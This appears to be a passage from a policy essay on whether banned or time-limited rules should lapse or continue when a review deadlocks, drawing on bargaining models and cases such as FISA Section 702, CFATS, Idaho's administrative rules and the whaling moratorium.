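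The officials were less well informed than the model's chair, who knows what everyone wants and never loses a vote. Only 69 of the 111 districts passed a budget on the first attempt. Another 25 needed two attempts, 13 needed three, and 4 needed four. Ladha and colleagues found no sign that officials learned from a defeat what voters would accept.

Oregon then changed the default. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected its budget could still spend at least as much as it had the year before. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The case is unusually helpful because the default changed while the districts and the method of voting stayed much the same.

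The failed votes matter as much for the guardian as the successful threats do. More than a third of the districts misjudged their first proposal but recovered because the law let them try again. A council might also reject a draft that asked for too much. If its first vote fell on the day the ban was due to lapse, it would have no second attempt, so a lapse clause should require the first vote well before the deadline.

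### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's default

The agenda-setter model ends after one decision, but the council would meet again. Under a continuation default, whatever the council agrees on now will also be the fallback at the next review, and members may vote with that in mind.

Suppose stolen virus samples make the next 20 years unusually dangerous, and the council considers extending the ban to licensed laboratories. A cautious bloc always wants this extension, while a permissive bloc normally opposes it but would gain 2 units from it while the danger lasts. There is an even chance that the danger will be over by the next review, in which case the extension would leave the permissive bloc 6 units worse off over the following 20 years. Neither bloc has 60 votes.

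Both blocs would be better off today with the extension. But if it continues by default, the cautious bloc can later refuse to end it. For the permissive bloc, the expected loss of 3 outweighs the gain of 2 now, so it votes no, which leaves everyone with less protection than they wanted. If the extension instead lapses after 20 years, the permissive bloc can safely vote yes.

Dziuda and Loeper (2016) analyze this problem in *Dynamic collective choice with endogenous status quo*. In their basic model, two players choose between two policies in each of many periods. Events change how much each player likes each policy. Both players must agree to change the policy, and the policy in place in one period is the default for the next. The players disagree more often than they would if the default were fixed. Even players with very similar preferences can stop agreeing altogether if they are patient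 enough.

Each player leans toward the policy they would rather have as the default the next time the two disagree. This makes disagreement more likely, which makes the default more important and gives them a reason to lean further. In an example from an earlier version, Dziuda and Loeper (2010), the players prefer the same policy 64 per cent of the time, yet as they become very patient, they almost never agree to change the policy in place. The bias is greater when a shock is likely to pass quickly, so members would be most reluctant in a short emergency to adopt an emergency rule that continues by default.

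A higher threshold makes this worse. In a version with many voters, the outcome depends on the last member needed for a change in each direction. On the council, these would be the 41st and 60th members at a threshold of 60, and the 26th and 75th at a threshold of 75. The second pair disagree more to begin with, and then exaggerate their disagreement because the default matters more. The deadlock range of 26 to 74 takes the number of supporters as given, so it understates the problem. *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018) extends the analysis to lawmaking and finds that this strategic polarization also grows when the policy environment is more volatile, as it would be if AI were speeding up biology.

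One result in the 2010 version favours sunset clauses. Over a long enough series of decisions, and under fairly mild conditions, the players do better in total if the default is always the same policy than if it moves with each agreement. This is because, as in the laboratory example, they can respond to present conditions without conceding anything in later decisions. Chicago Policy Review's *How Fear of the Future Causes Political Gridlock* (2017) likewise suggests that legislators would respond better to economic shocks if they could commit credibly to short-term measures.

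But the result favours a fixed default, which need not be a lapse. The drafter could make the ban the fixed default. The council could then suspend it for 20 years to allow vaccine research, and the ban would return unless the council suspended it again. Cautious members could agree to a suspension without fearing that it would become permanent. In the model, the best default depends on the players' preferences. A fixed default is not always better than a moving one. Dziuda and Loeper construct a case in which a moving default does more good, because a player who cares intensely about an issue concedes less often than one who hardly cares.

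They also explain why legislators might not adopt sunset clauses even when the clauses would help. A bloc that can pass its rule without an end date has a strong reason to refuse one, because the rule will then be the default next time. A bloc that can't may have to offer an end date to win votes.

### When a continuing default helps both sides

*Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2014) is much more favourable to continuation. Two parties repeatedly divide a fixed budget between a public good, which benefits both, and payments to themselves. Power shifts between them at random, and the party in power proposes the division. If they disagree, spending on the public good falls to zero under the discretionary rule but stays at the last agreed level under the mandatory rule, as US spending on Medicare does.

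The mandatory rule leads to more spending on the public good. It also makes both parties better off in expectation when they are patient, power changes hands often, and their views of the public good do not differ too much.

Duffy and Kim (2023), in *Public Good Bargaining under Mandatory and Discretionary Rules*, tested the idea with students at the University of California, Irvine. Pairs of students divided 100 points in each round. A player with X points in a private account and Y points in the shared account earned X + θ ln Y, where θ was 40 for one player and 25 for the other. The pair's combined earnings, 100 − Y + 65 ln Y, are highest when Y is 65. But a proposer who can keep every point outside the shared account will put only 40 or 25 points into it, depending on their θ.

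When the default is almost nothing, the other player has no leverage to insist on more. If the last agreed amount continues, the other player can reject a worse offer and still have the shared points. The proposer also has a reason to keep the shared account high, because there was a 40 per cent chance that the players would swap roles after each round. A large shared account would protect the proposer if they then had to accept or reject offers.

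The students put significantly more into the shared account under the continuing default, almost reaching 65. Duffy and Kim attribute the shortfall to fairness. Proposers gave the other player some private points, which in theory they could usually have kept. The experiment supports the mechanism, although students dividing points for an hour or two had much less to disagree about than governments would.

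A zero default gives the proposer more power in both this model and the agenda-setter model. It leads to more spending in the agenda-setter model, where a superintendent wants a bigger school budget, and less in this one, where the party in power would like to keep some of the money for itself. Protection from engineered viruses is a public good of the kind that Bowen, Chen and Eraslan describe, so a continuation default might stop whoever chairs the council from trading it away for private favours.

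A more important difference is that Dziuda and Loeper let circumstances change, while *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* assumes that each party always places the same value on the public good. Bowen, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, let those values change over time and found that neither a zero default nor a continuing default is usually efficient on its own. Spending swings with whoever is in power under a zero default, and either does the same or gets stuck under a continuing one. They got better results from mixtures of the two, including sunset clauses with well-chosen dates.

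Circumstances are bound to change in the 20 years between reviews, which brings the council closer to Dziuda and Loeper's model. But the players in that model can reverse any mistake as soon as they agree to, which ends the harm. Neither group of researchers allowed for a failed vote whose consequences are far worse on one side than on the other.

### An expected-loss test

Such a difference can be added with a short calculation. Suppose a review has ended in deadlock. Let p be the probability that the limit is still needed, L the harm of ending a limit that is needed, and C the cost of keeping an unneeded limit until the next review. A lapse then has an expected cost of pL, and continuation has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Lapse is better if

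pL < (1 − p)C, or p < C/(C + L)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the limit should lapse when it is more likely than not to be unneeded. If ending a needed limit is 100 times worse than keeping an unneeded one, so that L = 100C, the limit should continue by default when the probability that it is still needed is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. It should then lapse only if people are about 99 per cent sure that the danger has passed.

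A council that deadlocks is rarely that sure. If the machines had obviously become harmless, 60 members would probably vote to legalize them. A drafter therefore needs the value of p for reviews that end in deadlock, which will mostly be doubtful cases. Under this first version of the test, a ban on something very dangerous should almost always continue.

But later reviews may deadlock too. If each does so with probability 0.9, and any review that does not deadlock reaches the right answer, an unneeded limit lasts 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten, intervals on average. It then does 10C of harm instead of C. With L still at 100C, the cutoff rises to 10/110, or about 9 per cent. The table gives the cutoff for other values.

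| Harm of ending a needed limit | No later deadlocks | Each later review deadlocks with probability 0.9 | Each later review deadlocks with probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = C | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| L = 10C | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| L = 100C | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| L = 1,000C | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

The argument for continuation therefore depends on later reviews being able to end the limit. If every later review were certain to deadlock, the limit would be permanent, the losses from keeping it would grow without end, and the test would favour lapse even for a very dangerous technology. A high threshold makes deadlock more likely, so it weakens the case for a continuation default, though drafters often combine the two.

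More frequent reviews strengthen the case for keeping a rule in a deadlock, because C counts the harm from a wrong rule only until the next review. In the earlier example on intervals, losing a needed limit (L) did as much harm as 240 years of a wrong rule. L is therefore 12C with reviews every 20 years, which puts the cutoff at about 8 per cent, and 48C with reviews every five years, which lowers it to 2 per cent.

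### What the test leaves out

The council would have to agree on C and L, and its members may be deadlocked because they can't. A country that hopes to sell the machines will put C much higher than one that fears an attack. The costs also fall on different people, so adding them up hides a dispute about who should bear them. L is also hard to put a number on if it includes harms that cannot be undone.

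The test also starts on the day of the deadlock, but a known expiry date affects behaviour before then. Companies might build factories for virus-making machines in the last years of the ban so that they could start selling as soon as it expired, and they would then have money at stake in the vote. Madison's fear of speculators who profit as the date approaches applies here.

The largest omission is that the default changes how reviewers bargain, and so how often they deadlock. Suppose the fear of losing the ban makes members compromise, so that they deadlock at 5 per cent of reviews under a lapse default but 50 per cent under a continuation default. The expected loss before a review is then 0.05pL under a lapse default and 0.5(1 − p)C under a continuation default. With L = 100C and no repeated deadlocks, the cutoff rises from 1 per cent to 9 per cent, the same change that a 0.9 probability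 of later deadlocks produced.

However, the compromise might be a bad one. Members who fear a lapse may accept a rule of 90 when most of them want something near 50, and this would pass the test because the review did not deadlock. Opponents of the ban could exploit the same fear. With 41 votes, they could threaten to let the ban expire unless they got an unrelated concession, such as a trade deal, even if some of them privately wanted it to survive. The other 59 members could not be sure whether the threat was a bluff until the expiry date.

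## What happens when rules lapse because nobody decided?

In 2017 the lieutenant governor of Texas, Dan Patrick, made a threat of this kind by holding back a bill that the state's medical board needed to stay open. He wanted legislators to pass two unrelated bills.

### Hostage-taking at renewal

The Texas Sunset Act of 1977 closes most state agencies on a set date, usually every 12 years, unless legislators pass a law to renew them. Five were due to close in 2017: the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, and smaller boards for psychologists, counselors, family therapists and social workers. Hardly anyone wanted the state to stop licensing doctors. But in May a group of very conservative House members used up the time before an internal deadline, and the House's renewal bill died. A Senate bill remained. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presided over the Senate, wanted the House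 to limit property taxes and restrict which public toilets transgender people could use. The House offered a weaker toilet rule that covered only schools, Patrick rejected it, and the regular session ended on 29 May without a renewal.

Texas legislators meet in regular session only every other year. Between sessions, only the governor can call them back, and he chooses the subjects on which they may pass laws. Governor Greg Abbott called a session for 18 July with 20 subjects, but held back 19 of them until the Senate had passed the renewal. Legislators kept the boards open until 2019. Patrick got the special session he had wanted, but not the bathroom bill or the property tax limits he had wanted from it. Legislators passed about half of the agenda Abbott had set.

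Patrick was withholding the renewal to get something else, which gave him leverage only because the boards would close without it. If the default had been to continue, the boards would have kept licensing doctors while he waited.

A larger case began in Congress in the spring of 2026. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies, without a court order for each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They also collect messages between those targets and Americans, which the FBI can search without a warrant. Congress enacted Section 702 in 2008 with an end date and has renewed it several times. The latest end date was 20 April 2026.

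| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Renewal for five years, then for 18 months | Both failed in the House |
| 17 April | Extension to 30 April | Passed |
| 29 April | Renewal for three years | Passed the House 235–191, failed in the Senate |
| 30 April | Extension into June | Passed the House 261–111 |
| 11 June | Another short extension | Failed in the House 198–218 |

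Many lawmakers sought concessions in return for their votes to renew FISA Section 702. House leaders added a ban on a central bank digital currency to the three-year renewal to win over reluctant Republicans, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Congress approves short-term extension of divisive US surveillance program hours before expiration*. Nextgov/FCW's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reports that senators who wanted more openness obtained a deal on declassification in return for the extension into June. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026), a strongly opinionated account, blames President Trump for the final failure because he tied renewal to a voting bill he couldn't pass.

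Trump also lost Democrats who had long supported the programme when he chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said that Trump would have to reverse the choice before talks could resume in good faith (Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026)). This demand had more to do with the programme than a digital currency ban did, because Democrats feared what Pulte might do with the power to search Americans' messages. Nineteen Republicans also voted no, some over privacy. A vote against renewal can be a bargaining move, a sincere objection or both, and the tally doesn't show which.

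Section 702 expired on 12 June, but the surveillance continued because a court had approved the programme in March for a year. The law keeps such approvals in force until they run out, in this case on 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) describes a 2008 case in which the surveillance court held that very similar wording in an earlier law kept existing orders to companies in effect after that law expired. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, was therefore not quite right when he warned that nobody had ever tested this arrangement in court.

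The lapse strengthened those who want a warrant requirement. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden, the programme's best-known critic, said in November that he had never felt so close to real reform. Supporters are trying to revive the programme before the newly elected Democratic majority takes its seats. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as a bill it must pass. More than 25 civil society groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November. If Congress does nothing, from March the government will generally need a separate court order for each target and will have to show evidence that the target is a foreign power or its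 agent.

### When one objection is enough

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) required about 3,300 high-risk chemical sites in the United States to keep security plans and accept federal inspections. Congress had extended the programme four times. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it by two years, but it expired three days later.

The House had acted very late. During its debate on 25 July, members of both parties agreed to change only the expiry date and improve the programme later, according to the Congressional Record (2023). In the Senate, the bill could pass quickly only by unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse. Rand Paul refused on 26 July, arguing that the programme was a burden on business. The next day senators worked late to pass the defense bill and left for a recess until 5 September, according to HSToday.

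The Senate could have overridden Paul with a week or two of debate, but only two days were left, so renewal in practice required the consent of all 100 senators. The same thing could happen to the council that reviews the ban on virus-making machines. Its clause might require only 60 votes, but if a single member could delay the vote past the expiry date, 99 supporters would not be enough.

It is hard to find anyone who benefited from the lapse apart from Paul. Chemical companies no longer had to pay for compliance, but the National Association of Chemical Distributors, which represented some of those companies, had pressed Congress to keep the programme. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran it, had no power to reissue the standards itself. CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* says the agency can no longer inspect sites, make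 them report dangerous chemicals or enforce their security plans. It can only encourage companies to keep their precautions. The government also stopped checking people with access to the sites for terrorist links. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said that each day without renewal brought "greater and greater risk" (Bloomberg Law's *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023)).

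CFATS appears to be still lapsed more than three years later. CISA's notice remains in place, and 3E, a company that sells compliance services, describes an attempt to restore the standards through a defense bill, with support from both parties and the industry. Legislators have felt little pressure to return to the subject because nothing visible happens at a chemical plant on the day it stops screening its staff. The programme may also be getting harder to restart, since a vote to restore the rule would not bring back its inspectors. Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) reported concern that CISA might cut or reassign its chemical security staff and that companies would lose people who knew how to comply.

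One country's vote at the United Nations ended the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea, while the sanctions themselves stayed in force. The Security Council began imposing them in 2006 over the country's nuclear weapons, and they have no end date. In 2009 the council created a panel of experts to investigate breaches, and the panel needed a new mandate every year. On 28 March 2024, 13 of the 15 members voted to renew it and China abstained, but Russia, a permanent member, vetoed the renewal. The panel closed on 30 April.

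Russia had wanted the sanctions themselves to face regular renewal, and the other members had not agreed. It also had a more direct interest, because the panel had been investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. The sanctions stayed in force, since any permanent member can also veto their repeal. In October 2024, 11 countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up their own monitoring team, and its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between Russia and North Korea. The team has no UN mandate, and Russia and China can more easily dismiss its findings as those of interested parties.

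The drafters had made the monitors' mandate expire unless it was renewed, but let the sanctions continue by default. A country that disliked the sanctions could therefore stop the official investigation of breaches without winning any argument about the sanctions themselves. If inspectors need renewing more often than the limit they check, opponents of the limit will naturally try to block the inspectors' renewal.

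The World Trade Organization's ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software, lapsed in 2026. Members had renewed it since 1998, but they normally decide by consensus, so any of them can block an extension. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that a two-day meeting after the lapse settled nothing. The lapse leaves each government free to impose these duties but does not itself impose any.

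### Idaho's governor inherits the rulebook

Idaho legislators did not object to most of the rules they allowed to expire. These were administrative rules, the detailed regulations that agencies use to carry out state laws, covering matters such as which vaccinations schoolchildren need and how an electrician gets a licence. Under a statute reproduced in Justia's *Expiration of Administrative Rules* (2016), every rule expired on 1 July each year unless legislators extended it by law. They did this with one "going-home" bill at the end of each session, which they first failed to pass in 2019.

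The dispute that year was over the House's proposal that both chambers should have to accept a new rule, when in many cases a rule survived if either one did. The Senate passed a renewal bill by 35 to 0 in March, and the House passed it by 52 to 15 on 10 April, according to LegiScan's *ID S1205* (2019). It never became law, presumably because the chambers had approved different versions. On 11 April the Senate passed a second bill by 30 to 0, but the House sent it back to committee within hours and the legislature adjourned.

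Idaho's legislators left 736 chapters of rules, about 8,200 pages, due to expire in less than three months. Governor Brad Little could reissue them as temporary rules on his own authority or let them expire. The Associated Press article *Idaho governor has unfettered chance to cut state rules* (2019) called this "sweeping authority". House Republican Jason Monks called the outcome "a win for us" because legislators could check the rules again the following year (Boise State Public Radio, 2019). Davlin (2019) instead saw a legislature that had tried to gain power and had surrendered it to the governor.

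Little said he hadn't wanted the situation and planned no major changes, but he used it as a chance to trim the rules. His agencies held more than 40 public meetings on what to keep (Office of the Governor of Idaho, *Idaho administrative rules republished*, 2019). In May he proposed simplifying or dropping 139 whole chapters and parts of 79 others, together 34 per cent of the code (Ballotpedia, *Idaho legislature repeals entire regulatory code (2019)*). He reissued the rest in time, so nothing essential disappeared on 1 July. The agencies could probably move so fast because they were already reviewing their rules under an order he had signed that winter.

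This review, though carried out by the governor's staff, was more thorough than any the going-home bill had produced. The bill had given legislators one vote a year on 8,200 pages, too many to reconsider seriously in a single vote. In 2020 legislators tried to do better, and committees spent weeks going through every chapter, according to *Governor Little Processes Final Legislation* (2020), but the two chambers could not agree on the procedure and adjourned without a renewal. Little again republished rules as temporary ones to keep them in force. By then nobody feared the deadline, because everybody knew the governor would step in.

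Idaho stopped letting rules expire by default in 2023. Existing rules now stay in force, and legislators review each chapter once every eight years on a staggered schedule that began in July 2026 (Idaho Legislative Services Office's *Administrative Rules Overview* (2023)). At the 2019 count of 736 chapters, that would mean about 92 reviews a year. Before each review, the agency must report whether the rule is still necessary and why. An earlier bill that year would have kept automatic expiry but on an eight-year cycle. Its sponsors gave the same reason for change in the Idaho Legislature's *Statement of Purpose*, that the volume of rules had become unwieldy.

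The House also won its original argument, so a new rule submitted to legislators now takes effect only if both chambers approve it. A deadlock therefore blocks a new rule but leaves an existing one in force. People have already made plans around existing rules, which is a fair reason to treat the two differently.

### Laws that nobody had counted

The British government tried a lapse default on a much larger scale after leaving the European Union. Britain had kept thousands of EU-derived regulations, on matters from food labels to paid holidays, to avoid gaps in its law. A bill introduced in September 2022 would have ended most of them on 31 December 2023 unless ministers chose to save or replace them. Ministers could have postponed the date to June 2026 for some laws. The bill's supporters hoped a deadline would force departments to decide what Britain needed.

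The first difficulty was that the government didn't have a complete list of the affected laws. Its public catalogue contained about 2,400 in mid-2022 and about 4,800 by May 2023, as officials and archivists kept finding more. Any law they didn't find in time would have expired without anyone considering it. A forgotten law usually does little harm when the default is to keep it in force. Because the default here was expiry, people could have lost a right because a department had overlooked the regulation that created it, and they might have found out only when they went to court.

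The second difficulty was time, because ministers and civil servants had about 15 months from the bill's introduction to review the laws, and the environment department alone was responsible for well over a thousand of them. Parliament would have had little part in the review, because a minister could let a law end by doing nothing. Many members of the House of Lords objected because the power to decide would have passed to ministers, as it passed to Little in Idaho.

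In May 2023 the business secretary, Kemi Badenoch, dropped the general expiry and replaced it with a list of almost 600 laws to repeal, many of them already obsolete. All the others would continue. She said the growing number of laws and the risk of legal uncertainty had turned a programme meant to reform EU law into an effort to preserve it. With a deadline approaching, officials who had not had time to study a regulation were safest saving it unchanged. Members of Badenoch's own party accused her of retreating, but the new method at least required someone to name each law before it ended.

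The lapse default did force a decision here, but it was mostly a decision to abandon that default. It also led Britain to compile the catalogue, probably more quickly than it would have otherwise.

### A ban that Congress keeps renewing

Congress has had to renew a US limit on the use of edited human embryos every year for a decade, and the limit has never lapsed. It began in December 2015 as a rider, a condition added to the law that funds the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The rider bars the agency from accepting applications for trials in which researchers intentionally create or modify a human embryo to include a heritable genetic change, meaning one the resulting person could pass on to their children. Doctors therefore cannot legally try to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

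The rider works through a second default. Normally a company that applies to test a new treatment on people may begin 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency objects. Under the rider, the FDA must treat an application to test embryo editing as never received, so the 30 days never start. If Congress dropped the rider, embryo editing would not immediately become freely available, because the FDA could still examine each application and put the trial on hold. But the agency would have to make that decision, which it cannot even consider now.

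Congress has repeated the rider every year since, including in the act of November 2025 that funded the FDA until 30 September 2026. After that date the ban depends on the next funding act, or on a stopgap, which usually carries over the old conditions. Congress has to fund the government, so there is always a bill to attach the rider to. Staff start each new bill from the previous year's text, so leaving the rider out takes more effort than keeping it. The rider formally lapses unless Congress renews it, but in practice it works much more like a rule that continues until somebody objects.

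In 2019 a House subcommittee left the rider out of its draft, and the full committee put it back about two weeks later after a debate. That was a real decision, and the yearly deadline made it possible because nobody had to introduce a separate bill to reopen the subject. In most years Congress has discussed the rider very little. Its wording also prevents American trials of mitochondrial replacement, in which doctors combine the parents' genes with healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg so that a child doesn't inherit certain severe diseases. Britain legalized the treatment in 2015. Congress could have made an exception in any year, but its repeated renewals are poor evidence that most members have considered one.

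This is encouraging for the ban on virus-making machines, because it shows that a limit that lapses each year unless renewed can survive ten years of bitter disagreement about the rest of the budget. But the limit survived because it was part of a bill that legislators had to pass, and a council that met every 20 years to consider a single ban would have no such bill.

### When the deadline produced a decision

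Most of these rules lapsed despite having plenty of support. The House favoured CFATS by 409 to 1, all but two members of the Security Council voted for the panel, and no Idaho senator voted against renewing the rules. A lapse default is supposed to remove rules that can no longer win a majority, but in these cases it removed rules with majority support because somebody controlled the timetable, could refuse consent or held a veto. Hostage-taking exploits the same weakness deliberately. The Texas and Section 702 cases suggest that it works poorly. Patrick got neither of his bills, and Congress has not passed the voting bill that Techdirt describes.

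What happens after a rule lapses depends mainly on whether any official can act alone. Governor Little could, so Idaho kept its health and safety rules, but he gained the power to choose among them. Thousands of chemical sites lost their federal security standards because CISA couldn't act alone, though no official gained a similar power. Drafters can't avoid this choice by leaving it out of the clause, because people will look for a substitute. A week before Section 702 expired, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft an executive order authorizing surveillance, if necessary, to fill the gap. An interim power is safer if it covers only the existing rule and ends soon, because its holder then has less to gain from a deadlock.

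The number of rules matters at least as much as the interval between reviews. Idaho's legislators faced 736 chapters at once, and British officials faced thousands of laws. Both groups had time to renew or save them in bulk, but not to judge each one. A clause covering one limit would largely avoid this problem, but it would return if a guardian enforced several hundred limits that all expired on the same day.

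Deadlines worked best when critics used them to bargain over the rule itself. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it wrote into law procedures requiring FBI staff to get approval before searching for Americans' messages. The FBI counted 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. The law wasn't the only cause of the drop, because the FBI had already adopted the procedures internally, but it made them harder to abandon. Supporters of renewal needed votes by a certain date, so they listened to critics who had been complaining about the searches for years.

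A drafter could keep that pressure and still make accidental lapses less likely by guaranteeing a vote. The clause would require the council to vote, some months before the existing limit expired, on renewing it unchanged and with nothing else attached. No chair or single member could cancel or delay the vote. This would probably have saved CFATS and made Texas's special session unnecessary. It would not have saved the UN panel, because the Security Council did vote a month before the mandate ran out, and Russia vetoed the renewal.

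## What happens when rules continue because nobody decided?

If the UN panel on North Korea had kept its mandate until the Security Council voted to end it, Russia could not have closed the panel alone. A continuation default protects a rule against a lone veto, a crowded timetable or a missed deadline, but it protects the rule equally well when most of the reviewers have come to oppose it.

### A whaling ban with a review due by 1990

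In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which governments created in 1946 to manage whale hunting, voted to halt commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. It had refused a similar request from a UN conference ten years earlier, when it had only 14 members and preferred to regulate each whale stock separately. By 1982 it had far more members, many of which did not hunt whales.

The ban is in paragraph 10(e) of the commission's Schedule, a binding list of catch rules. It sets every commercial catch limit at zero for the first season "and thereafter". Under the same paragraph, "by 1990 at the latest the Commission will undertake a comprehensive assessment" of the ban's effect on whale stocks and will consider other limits. The commission therefore had a deadline for the review but only had to consider a change, and the word "thereafter" meant the ban would continue if it decided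 nothing.

Changing the Schedule takes a three-quarters majority, while a resolution needs only a simple majority, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). A resolution can't alter a catch limit. The ban passed by 25 votes to 7 with five abstentions, one vote more than it needed. Repealing it would take the same three-quarters majority. If all 89 current members voted, that would be 67 votes, so 23 supporters could keep the ban.

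The commission met in July 1990, the year the review was due. The International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946 Amendments to the Schedule* (1990), a circular to governments, shows that members moved the dates in the catch tables forward by a season. The zero limits stayed. Scientists had started the assessment and later designed a cautious formula for calculating safe catches. The commission accepted the formula in 1994 but would not use it until members agreed on how to inspect whaling ships. In 2006 it acknowledged that those talks had reached an impasse. The commission did a good deal of reviewing, but nobody ever had to make the decision the review was meant to inform.

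Opinion in the commission has swung widely since then without moving the limits.

| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Effect on catch limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Set all commercial limits at zero | 25 | 7 | Zero from 1985–86 |
| 2006 | Declare the ban "no longer necessary" | 33 | 32 | None |
| 2018 | Allow some commercial whaling | 27 | 41 | None |
| 2024 | Support the ban | 37 | 12 | None |

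The 2006 declaration gave the pro-whaling countries their first majority in a quarter of a century, according to Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*, but they were 16 votes short of the 49 needed to change the Schedule.

Countries that could not change the ban on commercial whaling found ways out of it. A government that objects to a Schedule change within 90 days isn't bound by it. Norway objected, and has hunted commercially under its objection since 1993. The Soviet Union also objected. Russia continued the Soviet membership, according to the International Whaling Commission's *1946 Whaling Convention Schedule* (2019), and has kept the objection. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation exempting it from the ban. Japan withdrew its objection in the 1980s under American pressure and for three decades killed whales under scientific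 permits. It left the commission in 2019, after losing the 2018 vote, and resumed commercial hunting in its own waters. The ban therefore binds none of the three countries that still hunt whales commercially. These exits probably helped the ban to last, because the governments that had the most to gain from repeal no longer needed it.

The latest attempt to reopen the question came in Hobart, Tasmania, in autumn 2026. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026) describes a resolution from Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries that set out a path back to commercial whaling. Grenada, which had not sponsored the resolution, withdrew it on the last day. After a similar proposal was withdrawn in 2024, Antigua and Barbuda had promised to try again in Australia, according to *Global Whaling Ban Stays in Place After IWC Meeting* (The Tico Times,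 2024).

Whaling countries can read this history as a broken promise. The commission adopted a pause so that scientists could count whales, the scientists produced a formula for safe catches, and a majority once voted that the pause was no longer necessary. Conservationists see a protection that survived because it was hard to end. ORCA's *Whales at a Crossroads* (2026) credits the ban with halting industrial slaughter and giving some whale populations a chance to begin recovering.

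The vote counts support both accounts, at different dates. If the ban had required renewal by a three-quarters vote, it would have lapsed in 2006, when it had only 32 of 65 votes. In 2024, the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling* recorded 37 governments in favour and 12 against, which would have been exactly enough. If Japan had still been a member and voted no, renewal would have needed two more supporters. Governments might have voted differently if the ban had really been at stake. The default kept the ban in force after it lost its majority, and it later regained one.

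People's reasons for supporting the ban have also changed. Paragraph 10(e) concerns only the state of whale stocks, but many people now oppose killing whales however many there are. They may be right, but the commission never adopted the ban for that reason, and because the ban continues by default, they have not had to win three-quarters of the votes for it. They do need that majority for new protections. Supporters have sought a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic since the 1990s and fell short again in Hobart, according to taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026).

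### The reverse veto

The UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq on 6 August 1990, four days after Iraqi troops invaded Kuwait, and set no end date for the ban. A Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Ending an open-ended resolution normally takes another resolution, so any permanent member can keep existing sanctions in force even if the other 14 members want to end them. The legal scholar David Caron called this power a "reverse veto" in 1993. Galbraith (2015) writes in *Ending Security Council Resolutions* that the United States used it to block any easing of the sanctions on Iraq.

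Resolution 687, which set the terms of peace in April 1991, required the Council to review Iraq's conduct every 60 days and decide whether to reduce or lift the ban on sales to the country. The ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its long-range missiles. None of the roughly 40 reviews due before September 1998 ended the sanctions. The Council suspended the reviews that month because Iraq had stopped cooperating with weapons inspectors.

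In the expected-loss test, reviews every 60 days would normally limit the loss from keeping a wrong rule. But the United States could veto lifting the sanctions at every review, so the relevant loss was from keeping them for as long as Washington wanted.

The Council's members also disagreed about what Iraq had to do. Resolution 687 referred to compliance with "all other relevant resolutions", and some members thought these included one on the Iraqi government's treatment of its own people, according to MERIP's *Security Council Conflicts over Sanctions* (1995). That resolution had no precise criteria, so members could always argue that Iraq had not complied. In November 1997, President Bill Clinton said the sanctions would last "until the end of time" or as long as Saddam Hussein did. A government that expects sanctions to continue whatever it does has much less reason to disarm.

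Relief for civilians had the opposite default: it lapsed unless the Council renewed it. From 1996 Iraq could sell oil to buy food and medicine, but the Council had to renew this exemption every 180 days. In December 1999 the Council offered to suspend the trade sanctions if Iraq cooperated with new inspectors. Global Policy Forum's *UN Security Council* records that China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained. Each suspension would have lasted only 120 days unless the Council renewed it, so a single permanent member could have brought the sanctions back by vetoing a renewal. Iraq refused the terms. The Council lifted the trade sanctions in May 2003, after the United States and its allies had invaded and removed Saddam.

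States can also put old resolutions to new uses. Galbraith notes that the reverse veto preserved the resolutions about the first Gulf War, which the United States later claimed as a legal justification for the second. Members that had voted in 1990 to authorize force to free Kuwait could not withdraw that permission 12 years later without American consent.

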